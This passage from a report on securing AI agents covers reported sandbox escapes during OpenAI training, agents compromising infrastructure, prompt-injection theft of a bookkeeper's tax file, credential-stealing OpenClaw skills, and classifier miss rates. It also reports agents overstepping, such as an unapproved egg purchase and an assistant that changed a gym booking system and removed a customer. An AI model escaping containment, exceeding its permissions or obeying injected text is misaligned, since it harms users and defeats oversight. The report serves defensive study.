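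Notification was also slow. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, when it sent a message to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the message was sent. The government has since set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and said the case will inform the AI legislation it plans for 2027.

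### OpenAI takes training offline

Despite the changes OpenAI made in August, an agent got online from a training sandbox in September, and the company took 2.5 hours to stop it, according to Stan (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

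OpenAI then removed the live connection. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the decision on 23 October, and *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) added that the models now work with a stored version of the web. An agent can still practise research on stored pages, but a stored copy of the Medicare portal has no live server behind it to break into. Stored pages go out of date, though, and cannot process a booking or a payment. The system that supplies them is also a permitted service, so it must not have a usable route to the internet.

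OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened the defences before resuming training. These findings show how hard it is to close an environment completely, even for a well-funded company that had recently had a scare.

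### How quickly an operator can stop an agent

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which the company's research models produce output. It can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, output also stops. By contrast, Claude Code by default continues without a sandbox when the sandbox cannot start.

But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision, and most of the delay in the summer's incidents came before anyone was ready to decide. AISI's agents had been misbehaving for about three days when an alert went off. AISI then ended all runs within an hour, so a faster switch would have saved it most of an hour. At OpenAI, eleven days passed between the July breakout and the alert that led to a full investigation. The Medicare breach may have gone unnoticed for as long as 54 days.

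OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, this rule would probably have stopped the evaluation, because the responders knew that the activity was real. Half an hour is still a long time for an agent that can send an email in a second. In the long term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

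Stopping the model does not remove what it has already set up. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there. Before restarting, an operator also has to revoke any credentials the agent obtained and empty any storage the next agent can read.

### The ten practices of October

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten recommended practices for preventing and handling such incidents. They cover preparation (technical controls and a trained organisation), detection (monitoring, and protection of the monitors), response (preserving evidence and shutting activity down), recovery (checking containment before a restart) and reporting (to affected parties, the government and the public). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that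 deploy such agents.

Under the first practice, operators should use a strict allowlist where possible and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible and limit communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's shared package service, which agents could write to from one run to the next, conflicted with the last two recommendations. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. An allowlist designed on that assumption would treat every permitted service as a possible way out.

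The agencies also want organisations to define and score near-misses, meaning events that did not defeat a control but could foreseeably have led to one that did. The failed attempt of 8 May fits that definition. An organisation that investigated it might have changed the package service before agents got online later that month.

Their definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, because an agent that follows injected text is acting on somebody's instructions, even if they are an attacker's. The theft of the bookkeeper's tax file would therefore not count as a control incident, although an agent that made an unauthorised payment on its own could cause one. A minimum standard for ordinary agents would need to cover both, since the distinction hardly matters to the client whose file was stolen.

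### What carries over to ordinary agents

The incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent will attack somebody. Most of the agents were working on hacking tests with filters switched off, and some of the tests may have had no solution. The model behind most of the Hugging Face activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. In a test built after the incident, adding the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT product made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

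The weaknesses in the controls generalize to other companies better than the rates do. A company's agents may share one login to a package service, a document store or a chat channel, as OpenAI's did, and the company may never have checked what that service can contact. Some remedies that work for laboratories are useless to most customers. A laboratory can use a stored copy of the web to train a model, but an agent needs the live web to pay an invoice.

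Agents in everyday use can also overstep in ways that network rules don't address. Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), discusses a press report about an assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The assistant needed access to the booking system for its job, so an allowlist would have permitted the connection.

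### An allowlist for the bookkeeper

The bookkeeper's agent needs to reach only three destinations for its morning routine. If the proxy restricted only which domains the agent could reach, the agent could still email the tax file to a stranger, so the proxy also has to limit what the agent does at each destination. The table shows one possible set of rules.

| Destination | What the proxy permits | What it refuses | What the bookkeeper has to accept |
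|---|---|---|---|
| Mail service | Reading messages and saving drafts | Sending, forwarding and changing settings | Sending every reply personally |
| Bank | Reading the balance and preparing transfers | Releasing transfers and changing saved payees | Releasing the payments each morning |
| Model provider | Requests under the bookkeeper's own account | Requests under any other account | Client data still goes to the provider |
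| Anything else | Nothing | Every connection | Fetching some invoices by hand |

Under these rules the agent can't leak the tax file, because it can neither send the email nor contact the attacker's website. It still prepares a transfer of 900 euros for the false invoice, and the bookkeeper might release it. The rule for the model provider is easy to forget, but without it an injection could direct the agent to upload the file to an attacker's account at the same provider. A list of allowed domains would not block that upload.

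Allowlist entries should name exact services. A large mail provider may also offer file sharing and online forms under the same main domain, so a rule that permits the whole domain would permit those too.

The list of allowed websites needs updating when a supplier sends a link to an invoice instead of attaching it. If ten suppliers do this, the bookkeeper can download the invoices by hand or add all ten websites to the list. Allowing only downloads from those sites would be safer than allowing full access, though even a download request can carry some data out in the web address. The agent's vendor could make this easier by showing which connections the proxy refused and offering to add a site for a single download.

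A blocked invoice link also puts the agent in much the same position as OpenAI's agent on 8 May, with a task it cannot finish because it cannot open a file. The harness should therefore have a set response to a refused connection. It could list the invoice as unpaid in the daily summary and move on to the next message.

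## Personal assistants on a user's own machine: encryption and stored credentials

An allowlist limits where an agent can connect, but a thief who copies the agent's keys can use them from another computer. Encrypting stored data is the usual defence against such theft. The assistant OpenClaw is a useful case for judging how much encryption helps, because it keeps a lot of data on its user's disk and criminals spent much of 2026 trying to steal that data.

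### What OpenClaw stores

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer, and the user messages it through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A background program, the gateway, receives each message and serves as the harness. By May 2026, OpenClaw was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

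According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, users should assume that anything in the assistant's folder may contain secrets. The folder holds:

- the gateway token, which lets whoever has it control the assistant
- login data for messaging apps and keys for AI model providers
- OAuth tokens for other services
- transcripts with private messages, file contents, command output and any passwords the user pasted
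- copies of files that the agent handled in its sandbox

The assistant also writes memory files about its user. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found that OpenClaw frequently kept such records in unencrypted text files or databases. The main protection is file permissions, which let only the owner's account open the files. OpenClaw also recommends encrypting the whole disk. But malware usually runs under the owner's account, and the agent does too by default. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, criticised early versions for keeping tokens and keys in unencrypted files and recommended the operating system's key store instead.

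### Thefts and exposures in 2026

In February, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen login data, reported that malware had copied a user's OpenClaw files. The thief obtained the gateway token, the private key that identifies the user's device, and memory files that probably contained notes, messages and appointments. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program in use since 2018. It searched the disk for promising file types and folder names, and had no special function for OpenClaw.

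Other thieves disguised their code as skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes programs, that give the assistant new abilities. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, researchers found 341 malicious skills in the public registry, and by February the number had passed 800, about a fifth of the registry. The skills mainly targeted a plain-text file of API keys. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported more cases in June, including two that stole data from Macs.

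By September, avoiding unknown skills was no longer enough to protect credentials. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes how attackers took over the release process of a legitimate memory plugin and published a version that collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials. The malicious code ran when the gateway started or the agent recalled a memory.

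A flaw in OpenClaw itself let an attacker steal a user's gateway token if the user clicked a malicious link. OpenClaw took a gateway address from the link and connected to it without asking, which made the user's browser send the token to the attacker. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), the token gave the attacker full control of the assistant and a way to run programs on the user's computer. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, warned of further flaws that could let attackers escape a sandbox used with OpenClaw or obtain API keys.

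By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own computer, but many owners made it reachable from the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 such installations on 31 January. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, compares a February count of 135,000 by the company SecurityScorecard with 63,070 in Censys data on 31 March. The two counts come from different companies, so the true fall is uncertain, though warnings probably persuaded some owners to close the connection. Strangers have also not necessarily broken into every installation they can reach. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that over 1,800 installations leaked keys or other sensitive data.

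Criminals also trade in this material. Claw Times, summarising a VentureBeat report, describes an offer to sell access to a chief executive's computer. The buyer would get every conversation with the assistant, keys for a trading account and what the executive had told the assistant about family and finances.

Poor storage of credentials is only one of OpenClaw's weaknesses. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, examined 342 security reports from users and developers and identified 521 weaknesses. Faulty access control made up 35% of them, exposure of sensitive data 18% and poor protection of credentials 7%. They did not check whether attackers could exploit each weakness.

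### What OpenClaw's developers changed

OpenClaw's settings can now contain a reference to a secret in a password manager or protected store instead of the secret itself. According to the May documentation, this was optional for each credential, and plain text still worked. A forgotten copy in a backup or an old settings file would still expose the secret, so OpenClaw added an audit command that looks for leftover keys.

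If the agent needs a new key, it can now open a masked prompt. The key the user types goes straight into the store rather than into the conversation, where it might be saved in a transcript. OpenClaw also removes recognisable secrets from logs, and users cannot switch this off.

OpenClaw's *Secrets* acknowledges that the store is a database protected by file permissions, and that references do not stop an agent with access to the disk from reading other files. OpenClaw does not count a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. That is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it leaves owners to set up those barriers themselves.

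### Four kinds of encryption at rest

The value of encryption depends on where the key is and which programs can get the computer to use it. Personal computers offer four main methods.

With full-disk encryption, the computer encrypts each block of data before writing it to the drive and decrypts it after reading. At start-up, the user's password or a security chip unlocks the disk key. From then on, the operating system decrypts any file that a program has permission to open. A thief who takes a switched-off laptop cannot read the drive, but malware that copies a file while the user is working gets a readable copy.

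File encryption gives a single file or database its own key, so a thief can't read a stolen copy without that key, even if the copy was made while the computer was on. But any program that uses the file needs the key, so an assistant that starts automatically needs the key stored somewhere it can reach. If the key is in the next folder, a thief will probably copy both.

An operating system's key store, such as Keychain on a Mac, is a safer place for that key. It encrypts secrets under the user's login and releases them to programs on request. A thief who copies the store to another computer cannot open it without the login, but malware on the same computer can request a secret just as the assistant does. Some systems check which program is making the request, while others release secrets to any program running in the user's account.

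A hardware-held key never leaves its chip. A program sends data to the chip, the chip returns a signature, and the remote service checks it. Malware cannot copy the key, but it may be able to request signatures while it is on the computer. This method works only with services that accept signatures, because an ordinary password or API key has to leave the chip to be used.

| Method | Lost laptop, switched off | File copied to another computer | Malware running as the user | Hijacked agent |
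|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Stops the theft | No help, because the copying program receives readable data | No help | No help |
| File encryption | Stops it if the key is elsewhere | Stops it if the thief lacks the key | Little help, because the malware can look for the key | No help |
| Key store | Stops it if the login password is strong | Stops it if the login password is strong | Some help if the system checks which program is asking | No help |
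| Hardware-held key | Thief cannot extract the key | Nothing useful to copy | Prevents copying, but not use on the same computer | Prevents copying, but not use through the agent |

Disk encryption would have made no difference in the theft that Hudson Rock reported. A key store would have made the tokens harder to steal, and a security chip would have kept the device's private key out of the stolen files.

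### Why encryption does little for a running agent

An agent has to decrypt data to work with it. In the version of OpenClaw documented in May, the gateway fetched all active secrets at start-up and kept them in memory in usable form. The gateway also sends the model readable text for each task, because the model cannot summarise an encrypted email. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can therefore make it use the data and credentials it has already decrypted, without having to break the encryption.

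*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 12 of 14 attempts to get credentials out of QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, succeeded. The successful methods included reading password files and listing the values that a running program holds. Signed-in sessions can be stolen too. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions*, reports on malware that takes over Claude sessions without the password.

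Auth0 concludes that the remedy is delegation rather than encryption, meaning the assistant should have its own limited permissions instead of its owner's keys. Auth0 sells login services, so the conclusion suits its business, but the thefts of 2026 mostly support it. Disk encryption is still worth having because people lose laptops and it costs very little. But a minimum standard that required only encryption at rest would be weak, because an assistant could comply and still send a client's file to anyone who wrote it a persuasive email.

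### Short-lived and narrow tokens

A stolen token is less useful to a thief if it expires soon and permits little. Services that use OAuth often issue a short-lived access token and a refresh token that obtains the next one. The refresh token lets an assistant work unattended, and OpenClaw keeps both in the same database. A thief who copies that database may be able to keep renewing the access until somebody revokes it.

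Narrow permissions limit the damage that can be done with a token while it still works. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 security suggestions from OpenClaw users, and least privilege was the most common kind, at 27%. One user recommended giving the assistant its own GitHub token that only lets it propose changes for someone else to accept.

Many services do not offer anything so precise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists overly coarse permissions as a weakness of OAuth for agents. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors that link agents to other services, which found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

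*AI Identity* (2026) traces part of the problem to OAuth having been designed for people. Agents often act long after their user has left and call several services in one task. Developers who apply OAuth without changes tend to let the agent reuse its user's token, or they give up and issue a permanent key with broad access.

### Credential brokers

Microsoft's proxy for Azure SRE Agent, which replaces a placeholder with the real credential, is a credential broker. OpenClaw now has one too, but it is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the owner saves a key in the protected store and names the exact websites that may receive it. The agent's commands get only a placeholder. A proxy on the same computer inserts the key into requests to those websites and blocks any request that would send the placeholder elsewhere.

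Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes much the same design for another assistant, Hermes. The health-care system in *Caging the Agents* also runs a broker beside each agent. Its developers had found keys scattered across settings files, some of which any account on the machine could read.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Sandboxed code could use GitHub through the broker, but the researchers did not find the credential in the code's environment, the usual files or requests to three websites that return whatever they receive. All 16 security checks gave the expected result. A connection to an economic data service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request.

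The manufacturer ran only sixteen checks, and Kenney and colleagues do not present them as a certification. They also rated several risks with and without the broker, on a scale up to 25. With the broker, the risk from keys pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4 and the risk from prompt injection from 25 to 12, but the risk from connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible because a broker hides the key without limiting what the agent can do with it. If the agent asks the mail service to forward a file, the broker adds the credential as usual. Microsoft's proxy also checks the operation, while OpenClaw's checks only the destination.

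OpenClaw's broker serves only commands that run outside its sandbox, and those commands can normally read the owner's files, possibly including the database that holds the secrets. OpenClaw refers owners who need stronger protection to external vaults.

### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan published a design that would give agents something like a passkey. With a passkey, the user's device creates a separate pair of keys for each website and keeps the private key, often in secure hardware. To sign in, the device signs a random challenge from the site. The browser supplies the site's address, so a fake site cannot obtain a signature that is valid for the real one. But each sign-in requires a gesture from the user, such as a fingerprint scan, so an agent working alone at night cannot sign in.

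The Agent Authenticator would replace most of these gestures with a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do:

1. A program outside the agent's control creates a key in the computer's security chip, for one agent and one service.
2. The user reads a draft mandate in plain language and signs it with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
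3. When the agent requests an action, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so injected text cannot falsify it. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs it.
4. If the action needs fresh approval, the user's device shows that particular action, and the user's signature covers nothing else.
5. The service checks the signatures and issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

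Copied files would then be of little use to a thief. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan discusses, malicious software packages stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers, using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. Under the new design, the disks would have held no reusable credentials, provided every service accepted the new keys. For services that did not, the authenticator would obtain old-style tokens through a broker.

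The design also grades how well a computer protects its keys, from level 0 for software keys to level 3 for hardware that also isolates the agent's code. For example, a service could require level 2 before letting an agent publish software. Grades like these would suit a minimum standard because it would not have to name a particular chip.

Ganesan has not yet built a full version, so the security analysis is informal. An attacker with administrator rights could get around the check on which program is requesting a signature. A hijacked agent could still do anything its mandate permits.

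### What these measures cost

If an assistant stores no refresh token, its owner has to sign in again whenever the access token expires, perhaps several times a day. Storing the refresh token avoids these repeated sign-ins but leaves a credential on the machine that could be stolen.

Encryption and credential controls disrupt unattended jobs most. A computer with an encrypted disk may restart after an overnight update and wait for a password until morning. An expired token or mandate also stops the work. In the version of OpenClaw documented in May, the gateway did not start if it could not fetch every active secret. The current version can start despite some temporary faults, leaving only the affected service unavailable.

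If a security chip breaks, its keys are lost, and the owner has to register the agent again with every service. Losing a file-encryption key makes the data permanently unreadable unless the owner has a recovery key, which also has to be kept safe.

Brokers need upkeep. OpenClaw's broker accepts only exact website names, and it cannot insert keys for programs that require an unbroken encrypted connection to the service. If a service offers only full access, no broker or chip can narrow the key itself, so the owner has to accept full access, do without the service or find a broker that filters individual requests.

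### OpenClaw and IronClaw compared

IronClaw reworks the OpenClaw idea to put security ahead of features. According to its Product Hunt launch text, *IronClaw*, it keeps credentials in an encrypted vault inside a trusted execution environment (a protected area of the processor) and adds them only to requests to approved destinations.

Pirch and colleagues attacked four assistants of this type, configured with the recommended default settings where possible. They played either a person with permission to message the assistant or someone who had written a malicious skill, and tried each of 16 attacks up to three times.

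| | OpenClaw | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Stored credentials | Files and databases under the owner's account | Encrypted vault |
| Credential broker | Optional, off by default | Built in |
| Tools | Sandbox off by default | WebAssembly sandbox for tools it calls directly |
| Successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of the 12 that applied |
| Harvesting stored credentials | Succeeded | Failed |
| Sending unauthorised messages | Succeeded | Succeeded |

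IronClaw did clearly better, partly because it lacks some of the features that the other attacks require. The testers could still read other users' data, change its configuration and tamper with its logs. The messages matter most for a bookkeeper, because even an assistant that fully protects its mail password can email a client's file to a stranger.

Encryption may not be the main reason the credential attack on IronClaw failed. The attack also failed on NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a container. Nvidia's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026) states that NemoClaw keeps keys in plain text, protected only by file permissions. The agent in the container had no direct access to the keys. The tests date from about May, so OpenClaw's newer protections might change some results for owners who switch them on.

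### Encryption and a broker for the bookkeeper

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is OpenClaw. Its transcripts contain parts of every tax file it has handled, even if the bookkeeper has since moved the originals. Disk encryption protects this data if somebody steals the laptop while it is switched off, but not against the email with the white text, because the operating system decrypts the tax file for the agent as usual.

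If that attack targeted the mail password, a broker would protect it, because the agent could send only a placeholder. But the broker would not stop the agent from sending the tax file, because the mail service is an approved destination and the broker would add the real credential to the request. The mail token therefore still must not allow sending. If the mail service grants drafting and sending only as a single permission, the broker has to block sending, which OpenClaw's broker cannot do.

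OpenClaw's broker works for commands but not for browser sessions, so the bookkeeper's signed-in browser needs a separate solution. Mail access would have to move from the browser to a connection that the broker can handle. If the bank offers no such connection with limited rights, it is safest to keep the bank out of the agent's browser. The agent would write a list of payments due, and the bookkeeper would enter them.

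Malware could still copy the assistant's folder. Running the assistant on a separate computer would reduce what the malware finds, and so would deleting old transcripts every month. Few bookkeepers would set all this up without help, so their security depends largely on the vendor's default settings.

If the bank supported an Agent Authenticator, the agent could prepare payments under a mandate that expires each quarter, and the bookkeeper would have to sign on their phone to release each payment. If the agent prepared a 900-euro payment to a supplier that does not exist, the phone would show it, but the bookkeeper would still have to notice that the supplier was fake.

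## Browser agents: human approval before high-impact actions

Human approval matters a great deal for browser agents, because on a signed-in website a payment, a deletion or a public post may take one click. It is also the only one of the four core controls that depends on somebody's attention every time. For example, the person approving a payment has to be paying attention to notice that the supplier is fake.

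### What the products ask about

OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, in early 2025. Futurism quoted OpenAI's broad rule that Operator should ask for approval before "finalizing any significant action". Emails and orders both counted as significant. Operator did not accept banking tasks or job applications at all. Sherwood News reported that in OpenAI's own test of 100 sample tasks, Operator made a consequential mistake in 13%, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI said its mitigations cut that rate by about 90%.

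Operator did not always follow the rule. According to AARP, the US organisation for older people, Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs without anyone's approval, in a case that a Washington Post columnist made public in February 2025.

OpenAI's next product, ChatGPT agent, asked for the user's approval before "taking actions with real-world consequences". PC Gamer wondered how narrowly the company defined those words. That is a fair question, because the definition determines which actions the user is asked to approve.

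Newer products combine approval with other checks. *Dots*, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, are always-on agents that each have their own computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. In November OpenAI added a wallet for card purchases. Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves with a security check such as a fingerprint. Meta's personal agent, Muse, also asks before each purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

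In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would by default stop asking users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The published details and test results are for Claude Code, the coding agent.

| Product | What a person has to approve | What the user can allow in advance | Other limits |
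|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Purchases and other actions with real-world consequences | Which apps it can use | Refuses bank transfers. The user has to watch while it sends email. |
| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase through the wallet | What the dot may do on its own | The agent never sees the card details. |
| Muse | Every purchase | Connections to shops, a saved payment method, access to the inbox | The agent never sees real credentials. |
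| Claude Code in auto mode | Nothing routinely. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval. | Narrow groups of commands, such as running a code formatter | By default, the check never approves sending code or secrets to an outside address. |

Approval requirements are most consistent for purchases, which suits shoppers. They are less consistent for the bank transfers the bookkeeper uses to pay invoices and for sending email, which was the more damaging half of the attack.

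### Who decides that a request is necessary

ChatGPT agent asks for permission because OpenAI trained it to, so a hijacked model may not ask. OpenAI warns on its help page that a prompt injection could make the agent fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious website. It advises users to avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything".

Having a second model review the agent's actions makes the attack harder, because the injected text must both mislead the agent and produce an action the reviewer accepts. The six cyber agencies do not consider this review enough for high-stakes actions.

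Fixed code cannot be persuaded to skip an approval check. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. But the code has to recognise an action before it can stop it, which is much harder in a browser. The harness may receive only the position of a click on a page, and the same click could open a menu or release a bank transfer. Checking clicks against a list of button labels would work only until the website changed its wording.

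The service that receives a click can identify exactly what the click does. OpenAI's guide for companies therefore recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a payment system should enforce the payment threshold. ChatGPT Wallet follows this principle for card purchases. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that agents pay without access to the card details and that every purchase requires a security check. A hijacked dot therefore has no card number to type into another website. The wallet would not by itself stop a bank transfer, or an order from a shop that already has the user's card on file.

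Meta puts its checks outside the part of the system where the agent works. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) writes that the agent runs in an isolated section of a virtual machine and can interact with the outside world only through a "Sentinel" it cannot override. Separate models outside that section look for injections. Meta also offers up to $130,000 for a successful injection that affects a single user, so it evidently expects that some may still succeed.

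### What a sound request contains

According to OpenAI's guide, reviewers should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, "not merely the name of a familiar service". "Send this client's 2025 tax return to this address?" meets this standard, while "Allow access to your mail?" does not. A payment request must also show the amount.

When an agent starts a bank transfer, the bank should write the approval request from the same data it will use to make the transfer. If the agent writes the request, a hijacked agent can describe a false invoice as a bill from a regular supplier. The agent must also be unable to approve the transfer itself. An agent that operates the whole browser could click "approve" in another tab, but it cannot supply a fingerprint on the owner's phone.

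An approval should cover only one action. If the amount or the recipient changes afterwards, the approval should no longer be valid, as European payment law requires for many electronic payments. Broad permissions can cause trouble even without an attacker. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out the man's address and arranged a pickup, and he didn't realise that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one that the man had already given. An approval request showing the buyer's name, the address and the pickup time would have helped in either case.

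If the owner doesn't answer an approval request, the system must treat it as refused. An always-on agent will often need approval while its owner is asleep, and a system that goes ahead after ten minutes without an answer has in effect made approval optional. Some legitimate work will have to wait until morning as a result. Requests should also expire, since a bookkeeper who finds forty of them after a holiday is likely to accept them all at once.

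### How closely people read requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests without reading them when there are many. The figure most writers cite comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week of command-line sessions, Amazon's coding tool Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of the agent's tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

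High approval rates alone don't show that reviewers are inattentive. If 99% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve 99% of them. Measuring attention requires inserting test requests that the reviewer should refuse.

Anthropic funded an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

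The exact numbers are uncertain. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval as the default. Still, the effect is large. Even if the true rate of stopping dangerous commands were three times as high, most would get through.

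Older research on browser warnings supports the same conclusion. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt of 25.4 million warning displays. The study found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a site's secure connection. Some of those sites were presumably harmless, so this rate also doesn't measure carelessness alone. Digital Applied also cites a 2020 review that found attention starts to decline after two or three exposures.

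Many users go further and turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts disabled, compared with 13.4% in Kiro. A product with too many prompts can therefore end up with less oversight than one with few.

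People seem to engage more with approval requests that are worth answering. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections will have been about style rather than safety, but they show that users had read the plan. A plan also describes the work in terms a person can judge, which a request to run a long shell command often does not.

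### Approval by a second model

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, which is a model that decides whether each action may go ahead. The March article describes how it works:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder.
2. For everything else, a fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
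3. If the filter objects, the classifier looks at the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After repeated blocks a person has to decide, and if no person is available, the program ends.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent might argue that the user had already approved something. Leaving out the pages and files prevents injected text in them from reaching the classifier directly. A separate scan checks that material for injections and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

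Reasoning in step 3 reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that Anthropic had collected from real sessions. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real actions, but misses rose to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

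Published miss rates vary greatly between tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the outside test that produced the highest rate.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Tester | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which the agent went too far | Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Vendor paid by Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% |
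| Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Not stated | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Deliberately ambiguous system administration tasks | Outside test, via Machine Heart | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The 17% probably represents nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81% is not comparable with the other rates, because the testers chose scenarios in which the user's permission was unclear. Also, many of the risky changes were file edits, which step 1 allows without running the classifier, though this is still a gap in the system.

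The classifier blocked far more of the clearly dangerous commands than the human testers did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having a tired person review the commands it allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

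The classifier's effect on injections is harder to judge. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without additional safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so the classifier could have prevented very few. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and attackers who can revise their texts after each failure usually do much better.

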